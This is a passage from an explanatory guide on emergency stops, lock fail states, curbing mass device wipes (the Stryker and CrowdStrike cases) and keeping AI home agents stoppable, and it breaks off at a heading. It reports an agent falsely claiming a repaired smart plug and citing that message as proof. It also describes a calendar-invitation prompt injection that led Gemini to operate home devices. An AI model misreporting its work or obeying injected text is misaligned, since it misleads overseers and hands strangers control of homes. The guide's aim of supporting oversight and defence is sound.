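- Category 0 removes power from the motors and other moving parts at once, so the machine coasts, drops or brakes mechanically.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then removes it.
- Category 2 stops the machine under control and leaves the power on.

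Category 0 suits a small drill, which stops quickly by itself. A heavy spinning drum may need category 1, because its motor can brake it much faster than friction can. Category 2 is useful for a robot arm that has to hold a part between two steps. Category 2 isn't allowed as an emergency stop because the arm still has power, so a fault or a remote command could move it.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires that a single action trigger the stop and that the button work at all times. The stop must take priority over every other function, but it must not interfere with freeing trapped people. The button is red, and any background is yellow. Once someone has pressed it, no start command may work until a person resets it by hand at the same place, and the reset alone must not start the machine. A remote administrator therefore can't cancel a worker's stop, which makes the button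 one of the strongest forms of local override.

A stop button in a phone app does not meet the requirements for an emergency stop, because the user has to find the phone, unlock it and rely on the network. Wireless emergency stops exist for equipment such as cranes, but they have to stop the machine if they lose the signal. Most homes have no emergency stop apart from the switch beside the cooker and the main switch at the fuse box, so everyone who lives there should know where these are.

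The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Like the directive it replaces, it requires an emergency stop on most machinery, with exceptions such as hand-held tools and machines on which a stop button would not reduce the risk. It also adds rules for connected machines:

- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not create a dangerous situation.
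- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to cause danger.
- Neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings in a way that could create a danger.
- Some safety components that use machine learning need an assessment by an outside body.

These rules come close to requiring independent limits, though a manufacturer can try to meet them with well-protected software. They apply to machinery sold from that date and to older machines that are substantially modified, so most equipment already in use keeps its old design. The regulation doesn't cover most household appliances, which fall under other EU laws.

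### Locks when the power fails

When the power fails, some electric locks open and others stay locked. A magnetic lock needs current to hold the door shut, so it opens, which suppliers call "fail-safe". Many electric strikes, which release the latch from the door frame, need current to open, so they stay locked, which suppliers call "fail-secure". The names are misleading, because a "fail-safe" lock would leave a pharmacy's medicine store unlocked in every power cut.

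People should be able to get out without electricity. With a fail-secure strike, an ordinary inside handle can pull back the latch while the door stays locked from outside. This arrangement, with a mechanical key for getting in, is usually best for a flat or a small office. Most battery-powered home locks leave the bolt where it is when the battery dies, so they need an inside knob that turns the bolt by hand. A lock that needs a code or key from inside can trap people in a fire.

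A lock's fail state protects people only when the power fails. If an administrator remotely orders a magnetic lock to stay shut, it keeps its power and the door won't open. Offices therefore put a green emergency release beside such doors. The release should cut power to the magnet directly. If it only sends a request to the access-control computer, the administrator, or anyone who has taken over the computer, may be able to block the request.

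### When stopping is dangerous

Some equipment protects people only while it runs, so an emergency stop that cuts its power may do more harm than the original fault.

If the extractor fan in a commercial kitchen stops, fumes from the gas burners can build up. Many British kitchens therefore have an interlock, which shuts off the gas when the airflow fails. In a fire, some buildings need to stop the fans that bring in air but keep the smoke extractors running, so a single button that stops all the ventilation would be a mistake there.

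Someone who depends on a breathing machine at home may have only minutes if it stops. The machine should have a battery, a loud alarm and a backup that a carer can use without a network. It should never run from a smart plug. Remote access can be useful for reading the machine's data, but nobody outside the home should be able to turn it off if the equipment allows that choice. The local off-switch should need a deliberate action, such as holding it for several seconds, so that a child or a cleaner doesn't turn the machine off by accident.

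Electricity holds a lift's brake open, so if the power fails, the brake closes and the car stops. The passengers won't fall, but they may be stuck between floors. Some lifts have a battery that takes the car to the nearest floor and opens the doors. A remote command to take a lift out of service should let it finish its journey first. Trapped passengers need an alarm button that connects them to a person. They should wait for help, because climbing out between floors is more dangerous than staying inside.

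### Testing the stops

A stop or cut-out can fail without anyone noticing until they need it, because the machine still runs normally. ISO 13850 sets a minimum reliability for emergency stops that allows up to about 3 dangerous failures per million hours, or one in 38 years. If a device fails at a rate *λ* per year and somebody tests and repairs it every *T* years, it will be broken for about *λT*/2 of the time. At the ISO limit, a device tested yearly would be broken about 1.3% of the time, so across 700 sites with one device each, about nine would be broken on any given night. Monthly testing would reduce that to fewer than one.

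CISA's *Critical Questions and Considerations for Cold Chain Storage and Dry Ice Operations* asks operators when they last tested their resilience, and how long they could keep goods within the safe temperature range if an attacker locked them out of the controls. A shop can answer the second question by testing an empty freezer with a thermometer. The test intervals below are suggestions, and a manufacturer's manual, an insurer or local law may require more frequent tests.

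| In a house | How to test it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms | Press the test button | Monthly |
| Way out | Open each outside door from inside without a phone, code or key | Monthly |
| Backup for medical equipment | Follow the supplier's instructions, with a carer present | Monthly |
| Mechanical door key | Lock and unlock from outside, with someone inside | Every 3 months |
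| Freezer alarm | Turn off the Wi-Fi and leave the sensor in a warm room | Every 3 months |
| Safety switch in the fuse box | Press its test button and reset it | Every 6 months |
| Manual heating control | Turn the heating on and off with the internet disconnected | Every autumn |
| Hot-water and boiler cut-outs | Ask a qualified engineer to check them | Yearly |

| In a small workplace | How to test it | How often |
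|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm and escape doors | Sound the alarm and check that the doors open | Weekly |
| Emergency stops | Press each one with the machine running empty, then check that releasing it doesn't restart the machine | Monthly |
| Green door releases | Use each one while the system is ordering the door to stay locked | Monthly |
| Cold-store alarm | Warm the sensor and check that the person on call answers, sometimes at night | Monthly |
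| Lift alarm | Call from inside the car and wait for a person to answer | Monthly |
| Manual cooling | Have the staff on duty run the cold store without the controller | Every 6 months |
| Heater cut-outs and kitchen interlocks | Ask the maintenance contractor to trip them and record the result | Yearly |

Staff should also repeat the relevant test after a repair, a firmware update or a change of contractor. Between tests, several signs suggest that a stop no longer works:

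- Boxes block the button, or somebody has taped over it because people kept pressing it by accident.
- The button no longer stays in when pressed, or the machine takes longer to stop than it used to.
- A manual control has started to respond after a delay, or only when the network is working, which may mean that a refit has turned it into a request to the software.
- A cut-out that used to trip often has suddenly stopped tripping. Someone may have bypassed it with a piece of wire.
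- The freezer alarm stays silent during a long delivery with the door open.
- Alarm calls go to someone who has left the company.
- The test log shows the same result in the same handwriting for every month of the year, including the month when the business was closed.

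## Preventing one account or one update from acting on every device at once

A thermal cut-out stops a heater from overheating, no matter what commands its controller receives. An office laptop has no comparable safeguard to stop an administrator from erasing it, so the limits have to be in the systems that send out commands and updates.

### The Stryker attack

Stryker makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds. It managed employees' laptops and phones with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets an IT department install software, change settings and erase devices. On 11 March 2026, attackers used Intune to erase tens of thousands of those laptops and phones.

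Stryker (2026) said in a securities filing that the incident had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. On 18 March, CISA (2026) urged other organisations to tighten control of their device-management software, but did not say how the attackers had got in. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the most detailed description of the attack, which an unnamed source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. According to the source, the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, an account with full rights over a company's Microsoft services. They then sent Intune's ordinary wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC (1 to 4 a.m. in Michigan).

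Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed responsibility, put the number at more than 200,000 and said it had closed offices in 79 countries. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on the day of the attack that Stryker's website listed employees in only 61 countries. The 80,000 figure is more believable, though it comes from one anonymous source.

Some employees lost the contents of their own phones. According to Krebs on Security, one employee told the Irish Examiner that this had happened to anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone. That may be too broad, because Microsoft's *Remove devices by using wipe, retire, or manually unenrolling the device* excludes personal Android phones with a separate work area from the full wipe.

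Stryker's medical devices kept working because they ran separately from its office network, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals had to order through sales representatives, and some patients waiting for personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. Stryker at first reported no malware, but on 23 March it said investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The company had fully restored its operations by 10 April (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). The attack still had a material effect on first-quarter earnings, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

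### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally stopped about a hundred times as many computers. Its Falcon software runs in the core of Windows, where it looks for signs of attack, and it frequently downloads new detection rules. One rule sent out that day used 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

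CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them couldn't start normally to download a correction, so somebody had to start Windows in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a 48-digit recovery key for the encrypted disk. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once. A bug in its automatic checker let the faulty file pass.

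Better protection of administrator accounts would not have prevented this, since nobody had stolen one. A careful release process for updates would not have helped Stryker, because a wipe command isn't an update. A company needs several checks to guard against both kinds of incident, and each check has gaps.

### Giving each account less power

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the rights its user needs. In guidance published within days of the Stryker attack, Microsoft (2026) advised companies to start by listing everyone with a powerful role and removing the role from anyone whose job doesn't require it. Companies can also limit which devices each remaining account can reach, as well as what it can do. If a company divides 80,000 devices equally among 20 regional teams, a help-desk account stolen from one team can erase only that team's 4,000. The most powerful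 rights can also expire after a few hours, so an administrator has to request them again for the next job.

Standard roles may grant more power than their names suggest. Microsoft lists Help Desk Operator, a built-in Intune role, among those that can wipe a device. Many help desks could manage with a narrower role that allows only the "retire" command, which Microsoft says removes company data and leaves personal data alone. This would also suit employees' own phones.

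Least privilege fails if the attacker gets an account that can grant rights, as apparently happened at Stryker. It also does little to stop an administrator who needs the rights and misuses them. Topping (2026) reported such a case in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*. In 2023 an engineer locked the company's administrators out of its network, and a demand for $750,000 followed. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison.

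### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval is meant for exactly this situation. Intune has offered it for several years under the name Multi Admin Approval, and CISA recommended it after the attack. Microsoft's *Use Access policies to require Multi Admin Approval* sets out the steps:

1. An administrator requests a protected action, such as a wipe, and writes down the reason.
2. Intune holds the request until a member of the approver group has read it and approved or rejected it. Approvers can't approve their own requests.
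3. After approval, the first administrator has to select "Complete", and only then does Intune carry out the action.

A company can protect wipes, deletions, scripts, app installations and changes to Intune's own roles in this way. It can also protect the approval rules themselves, which an attacker could otherwise turn off.

To estimate the benefit, suppose a company has ten administrator accounts, and attackers have an independent 2% chance per year of taking over each one. All ten stay safe with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so attackers take over at least one in about 18% of years. They take over exactly one with probability 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 16.7%, which leaves about 1.6% for two or more.

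| Rule for wiping devices | Accounts an attacker needs | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| One account is enough | Any one | 18% |
| Two must agree | Any two | 1.6% |
| Two must agree, but one of the ten can create new accounts | That one, or any two of the others | 3.3% |
| Two must agree, but all ten can create new accounts | Any one | 18% |
| Three must agree, and none can create new accounts | Any three | 0.09% |

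In the fourth row, an attacker with one stolen account creates a second and uses it to approve the wipe, so two-person approval makes the company no safer from theft than before. Even one account that can create another approver doubles the risk. Creating an administrator, or adding someone to the approver group, should therefore also need a second person's approval. Global Administrator is a role in Entra, Microsoft's login system, so approval for changes to Intune's roles may not cover it, and a company has to set up separate controls in Entra.

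The 1.6% probably overstates the risk of two separate thefts, because an attacker needs both accounts at the same time, and a company that notices the first theft within days can close that account before losing the second. But thefts are often not independent, which probably adds to the risk. If all ten administrators keep their passwords in the same password manager, one break-in there may expose them all. A 1% yearly chance of such an event would raise the total to about 2.6%. Software that counts accounts may also treat one employee with two administrator accounts as two people.

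Sources disagree on whether the approval step covers commands sent by programs. According to Microsoft's March guidance, it also applies to actions sent through Intune's programming interface. AdminDroid, which sells management software, warns that an app with its own permissions bypasses it. This matters because attackers steal apps' credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes attackers who compromised the supplier ConnectWise and then abused such credentials in Microsoft 365 customers' systems. A company can test its own setup by having an app try to wipe a spare laptop.

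### The new remote lock

In November 2026 Microsoft began previewing a way to lock Windows computers through Intune without erasing them. This is less drastic than wiping a lost laptop, but it is also a new way to lock people out. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft previews remote lock for lost or stolen Windows devices* (2026), the lock survives a restart, and only a command sent through Intune can remove it, not a password or a local administrator account. If attackers locked the laptops and then removed the real administrators' access, employees would have to wait until the company regained control of Intune or rebuilt their machines. Rasa Jurgutytė, a researcher quoted in Cybernews' *Microsoft’s remote lock feature isn’t the kill switch you hoped for*, gave the example of an attacker who locks 300 laptops at once.

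Approval may not catch this, because an administrator sets up the lock once, as a custom profile assigned to a group of devices, and afterwards locks a laptop by adding it to the group. Petri's *Microsoft Intune Expands Policy Approvals and Analytics for Stronger Device Governance* reports that Microsoft extended two-person approval to two more kinds of policy in February, but neither is a custom profile. Even if approval covered the profile, it might not cover adding 10,000 devices to the group a month later. This is also worth testing on a spare laptop before anyone relies on approval.

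### Signatures that need several keys

In Intune, Microsoft's servers enforce the second approval, so whoever controls those servers could skip it. A manufacturer can instead have its devices check the approvals. Each of *n* people has a signing key, and the device installs only updates with valid signatures from at least *k* of them. With five keys and three required, a thief needs three keys, and the company can lose two and still send updates.

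Another method divides one key into shares. Suppose the key is 7, and a computer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three people each get a point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the key, but one person alone can't work it out, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any number. Using a curve with more bends means more people are needed. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and the better ones let people produce a signature together without putting the whole key on one computer.

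ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, protects the key at the top of that system in a similar way. Each of its two secure sites has seven outside key holders, and at least three must take part before staff can use the key.

A higher *k* gives better protection against stolen keys but makes delays more likely. If each key holder has an 80% chance of answering the phone at night, a company can reach at least three out of five on 94% of nights, but all five on only 33%.

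Requiring several signatures stops a rogue engineer from releasing an update alone, but honest signers can still approve a faulty file. The CrowdStrike file would probably have received every signature it needed. Signers may also not know that a file has been tampered with. In 2020, attackers inserted code into SolarWinds' network software before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the result. To catch this, the signers would each have to compile the source code separately and compare the finished files.

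### Updating a few devices first

Staged rollout is the best protection against an honest mistake. The manufacturer sends the update to perhaps 1% of devices, waits, checks that they still work, and then expands to 10%, 50% and the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. That is still slightly more than the number of devices the Stryker attackers are thought to have erased, so a company with that many customers should start with a much smaller share.

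A manufacturer that updates devices in groups has to treat silence from a device as a failure, because a computer that has crashed can't report an error. The first group should include every model and common setup, but never all the machines in one hospital or all the locks in one building. A landlord whose building has several entrances can update one door and wait a few days before updating the others.

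Some faults take longer to appear than any reasonable staged rollout lasts. A thermostat update released in July may pass every stage and fail on the first cold night in November. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by writing an update that behaves normally until a chosen date. Someone at the manufacturer can usually skip the stages, and doing so should require a second person's approval.

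### Caps on commands

A rate cap limits how many devices anyone can affect in an hour. Intune's limit on bulk commands applies to each command instead, and most accept up to 100 devices at a time, according to Microsoft's *Use bulk device actions*. A simple script could still wipe 80,000 devices in three hours by sending 800 commands, one every 13.5 seconds.

If the company had instead capped wipes at 200 an hour, a three-hour attack would have reached 600 devices, or 0.75% of the 80,000, and the attackers would have needed almost 17 days to erase them all. Lost device time falls faster than the number of wiped devices because users wait in line for repairs. If staff can rebuild 2,000 devices a day, the last of 80,000 users waits 40 days, and the total loss is about 1.6 million device-days. With 600 devices, the last user waits about seven hours, and the total loss is 90 device-days.

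Omnissa, whose software competes with Intune, offers a stricter cap. In its example, once administrators have wiped more than 10 devices in 20 minutes, the system holds all further wipes and deletions until somebody has reviewed them. According to VMware, which used to own the product, the reviewer reads a log of the wipes and the reasons for them before accepting or rejecting those on hold. Holding wipes for review is safer than just slowing an attacker down, provided the account sending the wipes can't also release them.

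A cap has to apply to the whole company. If each administrator has an allowance of 200 devices, an attacker who can create administrator accounts gets another 200 with each new one. The cap also has to cover every command that does similar damage, including remote locks and scripts that delete files. Even then, attackers can choose which 600 devices to hit, and they may well start with the laptops of the people who would stop them. They can also stay just under the cap for days, so an alarm should go off when activity reaches the cap or comes close to it for several hours in a row.

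A reasonable starting cap is a little above the total for the busiest hour of the past year. If the company needs to erase 5,000 old laptops, two people can raise the cap for those serial numbers only.

### Delays, public logs and backup keys

A delay gives people time to object, as in the fourteen-day wait that Anderson and Fuloria proposed for smart meters. An office could make every wipe wait until noon on the next working day unless the user has reported the device lost. The user and a second administrator would both get a message and could cancel the wipe. The delay needs to be long enough for them to see the message, and a two-hour delay at Stryker would have run out at 3 a.m. in Michigan. The message also needs to reach them through a channel they can still use. Stryker's Irish staff had to use WhatsApp to find out when they could return to work, according to Krebs on Security, so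 a warning sent only to work email might have reached nobody.

Public logs guard against secret updates, such as one that a manufacturer sends to a single household under pressure from a government or a blackmailer. Before releasing any update, the manufacturer adds the file's fingerprint to a list that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. The device installs an update only if it comes with proof that its fingerprint is on the list. The log combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. This means a device needs only about 20 fingerprints to check one entry in a log of a million updates.

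Outsiders have to keep comparing the number at the top of the log, or the manufacturer could show one log to the household and another to everybody else. Somebody also has to examine the updates, because a harmful one can otherwise sit in a public log for months. The log would not have slowed the CrowdStrike file. Google publishes a log of this kind for its Pixel phones' system software.

Anderson and Fuloria also proposed backup keys for meters, to be used after an attack. Using one to replace a stolen main key restores control over devices that still run, but it can't bring back erased files or start a computer that crashes before it can check a signature. The backup key can also be stolen, so using it should require several people, who should practise once a year.

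### When there is no time to wait

These checks also slow down the people defending the system. If someone steals a laptop with patient records at midnight, the administrator should not have to wait for a colleague to wake up. Installing an urgent security patch tonight may also do more good than carefully staging it next week, since criminals can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs.

Some of the checks cause little delay in such cases. Wiping one stolen laptop is well within a cap of 200 an hour. An administrator can lock the laptop immediately without approval, because a colleague can reverse a lock, and then wait for approval to wipe it. The disk needs to be encrypted already, since the lock doesn't prevent a thief from starting the laptop from a USB stick. A manufacturer can send an urgent patch in stages of an hour instead of a day. An hour would have been long enough to catch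 the CrowdStrike fault, because the computers crashed almost at once.

Any administrator should also be able to halt a rollout or freeze all wipes alone, but resuming should require two people. A false alarm then causes only a few hours of delay.

For the remaining cases, a company can keep an emergency account. Its password and a physical security key are kept in tamper-evident envelopes, in a safe that two people have to open together. Any login to the account triggers a call to several managers, and afterwards the company changes the password and reviews every command. Microsoft's guidance likewise recommends a documented emergency route with a review after each change. The account can skip approval but should stay under the cap, because an attacker who resets its password remotely can get in without opening the envelopes.

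The vendor's own service can also fail. Many companies route their laptops' internet traffic through Cloudflare's network, which filters it. If that network breaks down, the laptops may lose their connection, and the company may be unable to reach the console that turns the filter off. Cloudflare's *External Emergency Disconnect* describes a stop signal for this situation that the customer hosts on its own server.

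The Cloudflare software on each laptop regularly checks the customer's server for a signal to disconnect. It verifies the server by its certificate fingerprint and contacts it by IP address, so the check doesn't depend on the domain name system. If the server sends the signal, the software disconnects from Cloudflare, even if Cloudflare's console is set to keep it connected. If the server gives no valid response, nothing changes, so a server crash doesn't disconnect anyone.

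This shows that a vendor can build a switch that works without the vendor, but this one disconnects only Cloudflare's software, and only on Windows, macOS and Linux computers, not phones. A disconnected laptop can get stuck that way if the customer's server then fails. Cloudflare doesn't log these disconnections, so the customer has to keep its own record. Whoever controls the server can remove the traffic filter from every laptop at once, so changes to it should require approval from two people, with an emergency route for outages.

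### When approval has become a formality

Two-person approval gets weaker as people get used to it. A busy approver who trusts the colleague asking, and who found nothing wrong with the last 200 requests, is less likely to check the next one carefully. According to Microsoft's instructions for the feature, Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, so Microsoft suggests contacting them directly about urgent ones. Approvers therefore get used to messages asking them to approve something quickly, and an attacker would send the same kind of message.

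An auditor can find much of the evidence in the records. According to Microsoft, Intune's audit logs keep every request, approval and written reason. The auditor should compare how long each approval took with how long the request would take to read. Someone who approved a 300-line script after eight seconds did not read it. Other bad signs are reasons such as "as discussed" or "urgent", approvals by someone who was on holiday, and a request and its approval coming from the same computer.

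Having no rejections at all is also suspicious. If 2% of honest requests contain a mistake that a careful reader would notice, the chance that 300 requests contain none is about 0.2%. A team may correct its mistakes by phone before submitting a request, so the auditor should ask about this before drawing a conclusion.

AI recommendations are making these records harder to interpret. Since spring 2026, Microsoft has been previewing an AI agent whose risk assessments appear on Intune's approval screen for one type of script. The assessments may help an approver who doesn't know the scripting language well. They also make it easy to approve whatever the agent recommends, and the log will look the same whether or not the approver reviewed the script. The auditor can check how often approvers disagreed with the agent, and ask them to explain a few recent scripts in their own words.

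The most convincing test is to submit some bad requests. With management's permission, the auditor asks an administrator to request a wipe of the wrong spare laptop, or to submit a script that plainly doesn't match its description. Somebody has to be ready to cancel any bad request that is approved. If the auditor plants five, an approver who reads only half of all requests will catch all five about 3% of the time, so even a small test is informative. The auditor should spread the five over several months, because approvers read everything carefully in the week after they hear about an audit.

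## Giving an AI agent control and keeping the means to stop it

An AI agent can stay logged in to dozens of systems and send commands at any hour, often without anyone asking for each one, whereas a human administrator usually logs in to do one job and then logs out. In a family home, the agent might have access to the thermostat, the door lock, the email account and a payment card. An intruder used to have to break into each of these separately, but could now reach them all by taking over the agent.

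OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that a Dot works on its own virtual computer, can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, and can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager such as 1Password. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots will find ways to help before the user asks. Companies on its Enterprise plan get Dots by default.

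ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX, but these figures don't show how many people use a Dot. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Probably only some of them let the agent operate anything in their homes.

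Each of these agents shares its model with many others, so the model provider can change how all of them behave at once. In its December announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI said that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. Many users will welcome the change, but someone who tested in October when their Dot asks for permission now has to test it again, even if they haven't changed the settings.

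Agents that share a model also share its mistakes. A thousand of them may all misread a thermostat on the night the clocks change, whereas human housekeepers would misread it on different days and in different ways.

### How well agents run a home

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best of the 13 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of them. It got 94% of simple commands right, but only 64% of the tasks that required setting up a rule to run later, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects movement. Newer models may do better, but at 94%, a household that gives 20 simple commands a day would see about one go wrong daily. People usually notice when the wrong lamp comes on, but they may not discover a faulty rule for weeks.

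Agents do worse when something has already broken. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested six models on 25 problems such as power failures, lost cloud services and bad updates. They used the F1 score, which falls when an agent misses a necessary command or sends an unnecessary one. The best score was 48.6%, plus or minus about ten points, compared with 89.9% on ordinary tasks involving several devices. Each answer is scored against a reference answer, so an agent that found a different but equally good repair would presumably score lower.

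*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), a larger study from November, put nine models in charge of a Home Assistant system with simulated devices and then cut the power. The agents had four hours' warning, one hour's or none. They had to charge an electric car before the outage, ration its battery during it, and return every device to its earlier state afterwards. Each model ran with two sets of instructions and 15 starting conditions, for a total of 810 runs.

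With the basic instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 96% of the faults and Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, repaired 94%. GPT-5 nano repaired only 20%. With the second set of instructions, which was longer and written by an optimisation program, Qwen left more charge in the car (28% instead of 20%) but met only 62% of the electricity demand of the home's critical devices instead of 84%. Five other models showed a similar trade-off. The models had not changed, so a provider or installer who rewrites an agent's instructions can also change which devices lose power first.

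Some of the individual mistakes were worse than the averages suggest. One model turned off a fridge that the system had marked as critical. Another, GPT-5 mini, could not reconnect a television's smart plug, so it sent Home Assistant a message that the plug was online and then used that message as proof that the repair had worked. A disconnected television plug does little harm, but a similar false message about a freezer sensor could hide a real failure. The study used one test home, and none of its models was as strong as GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched Dots on, so the results are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

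### Instructions from a stranger

An agent can also follow instructions from the wrong person. AI models receive their owner's instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text, so they may obey a command that someone has placed in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate the lights, shutters and boiler in the recipient's home. The assistant read the instructions when the recipient asked about the day's appointments. The sender needed no password for any of the devices. Google said it had since strengthened its defences, including by asking users to confirm some actions.

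Almost anyone can send a household an invitation or an email. If an agent reads these messages and can also operate the boiler, the list of holders for the boiler should include everyone who can send one. Using separate agents for messages and the home prevents senders from controlling the boiler this way, as long as the message agent can't give instructions to the home agent.

### When an agent should ask first

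*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason for an agent to let people stop it. In the game, a robot tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and leave the person free to switch it off. The person knows whether the plan is good.

Suppose an agent plans to turn the heating down for the afternoon because it thinks the flat is empty. The plan is worth +10 to the household if the agent is right (an 80% chance) and −20 if somebody is ill in bed (a 20% chance).

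- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the person is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

If the plan has an uncertain value *U*, deferring is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the average of *U*, the value of acting without deferring, or less than 0, the value of not acting, so deferring is at least as good as either. The advantage comes from the agent's uncertainty, so an agent that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring.

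Deferring stops being the best choice if the person makes too many mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the person chooses wrongly, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. With one mistake in ten, it is worth 6.8 and is still the best choice. With one in three, it is worth 4, the same as acting, and with one in two, it is worth 2. An agent that reasoned this way and expected its owner to be wrong more than a third of the time would conclude that it should act without asking. People therefore need a way to stop the agent that works regardless of what it has concluded.

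It also fails if the person with the switch isn't the one affected. Suppose the flat has a tenant, the values above are the tenant's, and the agent asks the landlord, who holds the switch. A landlord who saves money whenever the heating is down will approve the plan every time, so the tenant gets 4, the same as if the agent had never asked. A landlord who refuses every request leaves the tenant with 0, although acting would have been worth 4. A landlord who wants to force the tenant out might approve the plan only when someone is ill at home, which is worth 0.2 × −20 = −4 to the tenant.

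The calculation leaves out the interruption and delay caused by asking. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting in the example, so it makes sense only if the interruption and delay reduce its value by less than 4. If an agent switches a lamp correctly 98% of the time, and each action is worth +1 when right and −1 when wrong, acting is worth 0.96 and asking is worth 0.98. That gain of 0.02 is hardly worth a message on someone's phone. If the agent unlocks a front door correctly 99.9% of the time, with the same +1 when right but −1,000 when a burglar walks in, acting is worth slightly less than nothing and asking is worth almost 1. The agent therefore needs permission only for the door, even though it is more reliable with the door than with the lamp.

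### Authorising an agent

Before an agent gets control of anything important, its owner should:

1. create a separate login for it in each system, with only the rights it needs there
2. give each login an end date
3. require confirmation for unlocking doors, large heating changes, payments, deletions and changes to anyone's access
4. keep a log that the agent can't edit
5. set up a stop that doesn't pass through the agent, and try it out

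With separate logins, the owner can take away the agent's access to the lock without losing the heating schedule. The agent should never have the owner's main login or the email account that receives password resets. Home Assistant has a limited interface that lets a model operate only the devices the owner has selected and excludes administrative tasks. This interface will be enough for most households.

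Offices have an additional problem when many people use one agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends giving a shared agent a service account, which belongs to no individual employee. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents in the chat program Slack generally use a shared connection because Slack can't pause a task while each person signs in. A receptionist who can't open the payroll system might therefore get the agent to open it. The safest rule is to give the agent no more access than the least trusted person who can write to it.

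A long-lived access token in Home Assistant lasts ten years unless someone deletes it, so it makes a poor login for an agent. In their October tests, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave the agent a temporary token that the user could revoke at any time, and withheld the tools for the operating system and network settings. When they asked for information from the restricted areas, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. The restriction did not depend on the agent obeying an instruction, because the agent had no means of access.

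### HearthNet's permissions for single actions

A login that expires still allows any number of commands until then. In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a home system in which every command that changes a device needs its own short-lived permission. A main AI agent, on a small computer in the home, divides the user's request into tasks. Other agents work out the commands but can't carry them out until the main agent issues a permission for each one.

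The permission names the agent that may act, the device, the operation and the allowed range of values. It also has an expiry time and records which version of the home's stored state the main agent was using. Simple software in front of each device rejects a command if its permission is missing, has expired, covers something else or is based on an outdated version of that state. Suppose an agent gets permission to unlock the door for a courier at two in the afternoon but crashes before doing so. If it restarts at midnight and tries again, the door stays locked.

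The researchers tried this with four agents and about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. They restarted an agent and had it repeat an old command. The system rejected all five commands based on outdated information and all five with expired or invalid permissions, and it rejected no valid ones. Five successes out of five are stronger evidence for this check, which only compares stored values, than they would be for an AI model's judgement. A system that failed 45% of the time would still succeed five times out of five in about one series out of twenty. The agents were less reliable than the check. When a user wrote that they were working from home that day, the agents adjusted the lights, speaker and television correctly in four trials out of five. In the fifth, one of them mistook an app's icon.

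Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash but would not turn against the user, and did not test hijacked agents. This is a serious gap because the main agent issues every permission. A stranger who misled it with a calendar invitation might get a valid permission to open the door. HearthNet's short-lived permissions protect against old and misdirected commands, but a person still needs to confirm that the lock should open. The system also depends on AI models from outside providers, although the devices and records stay under local control.

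### Confirmations that people will read

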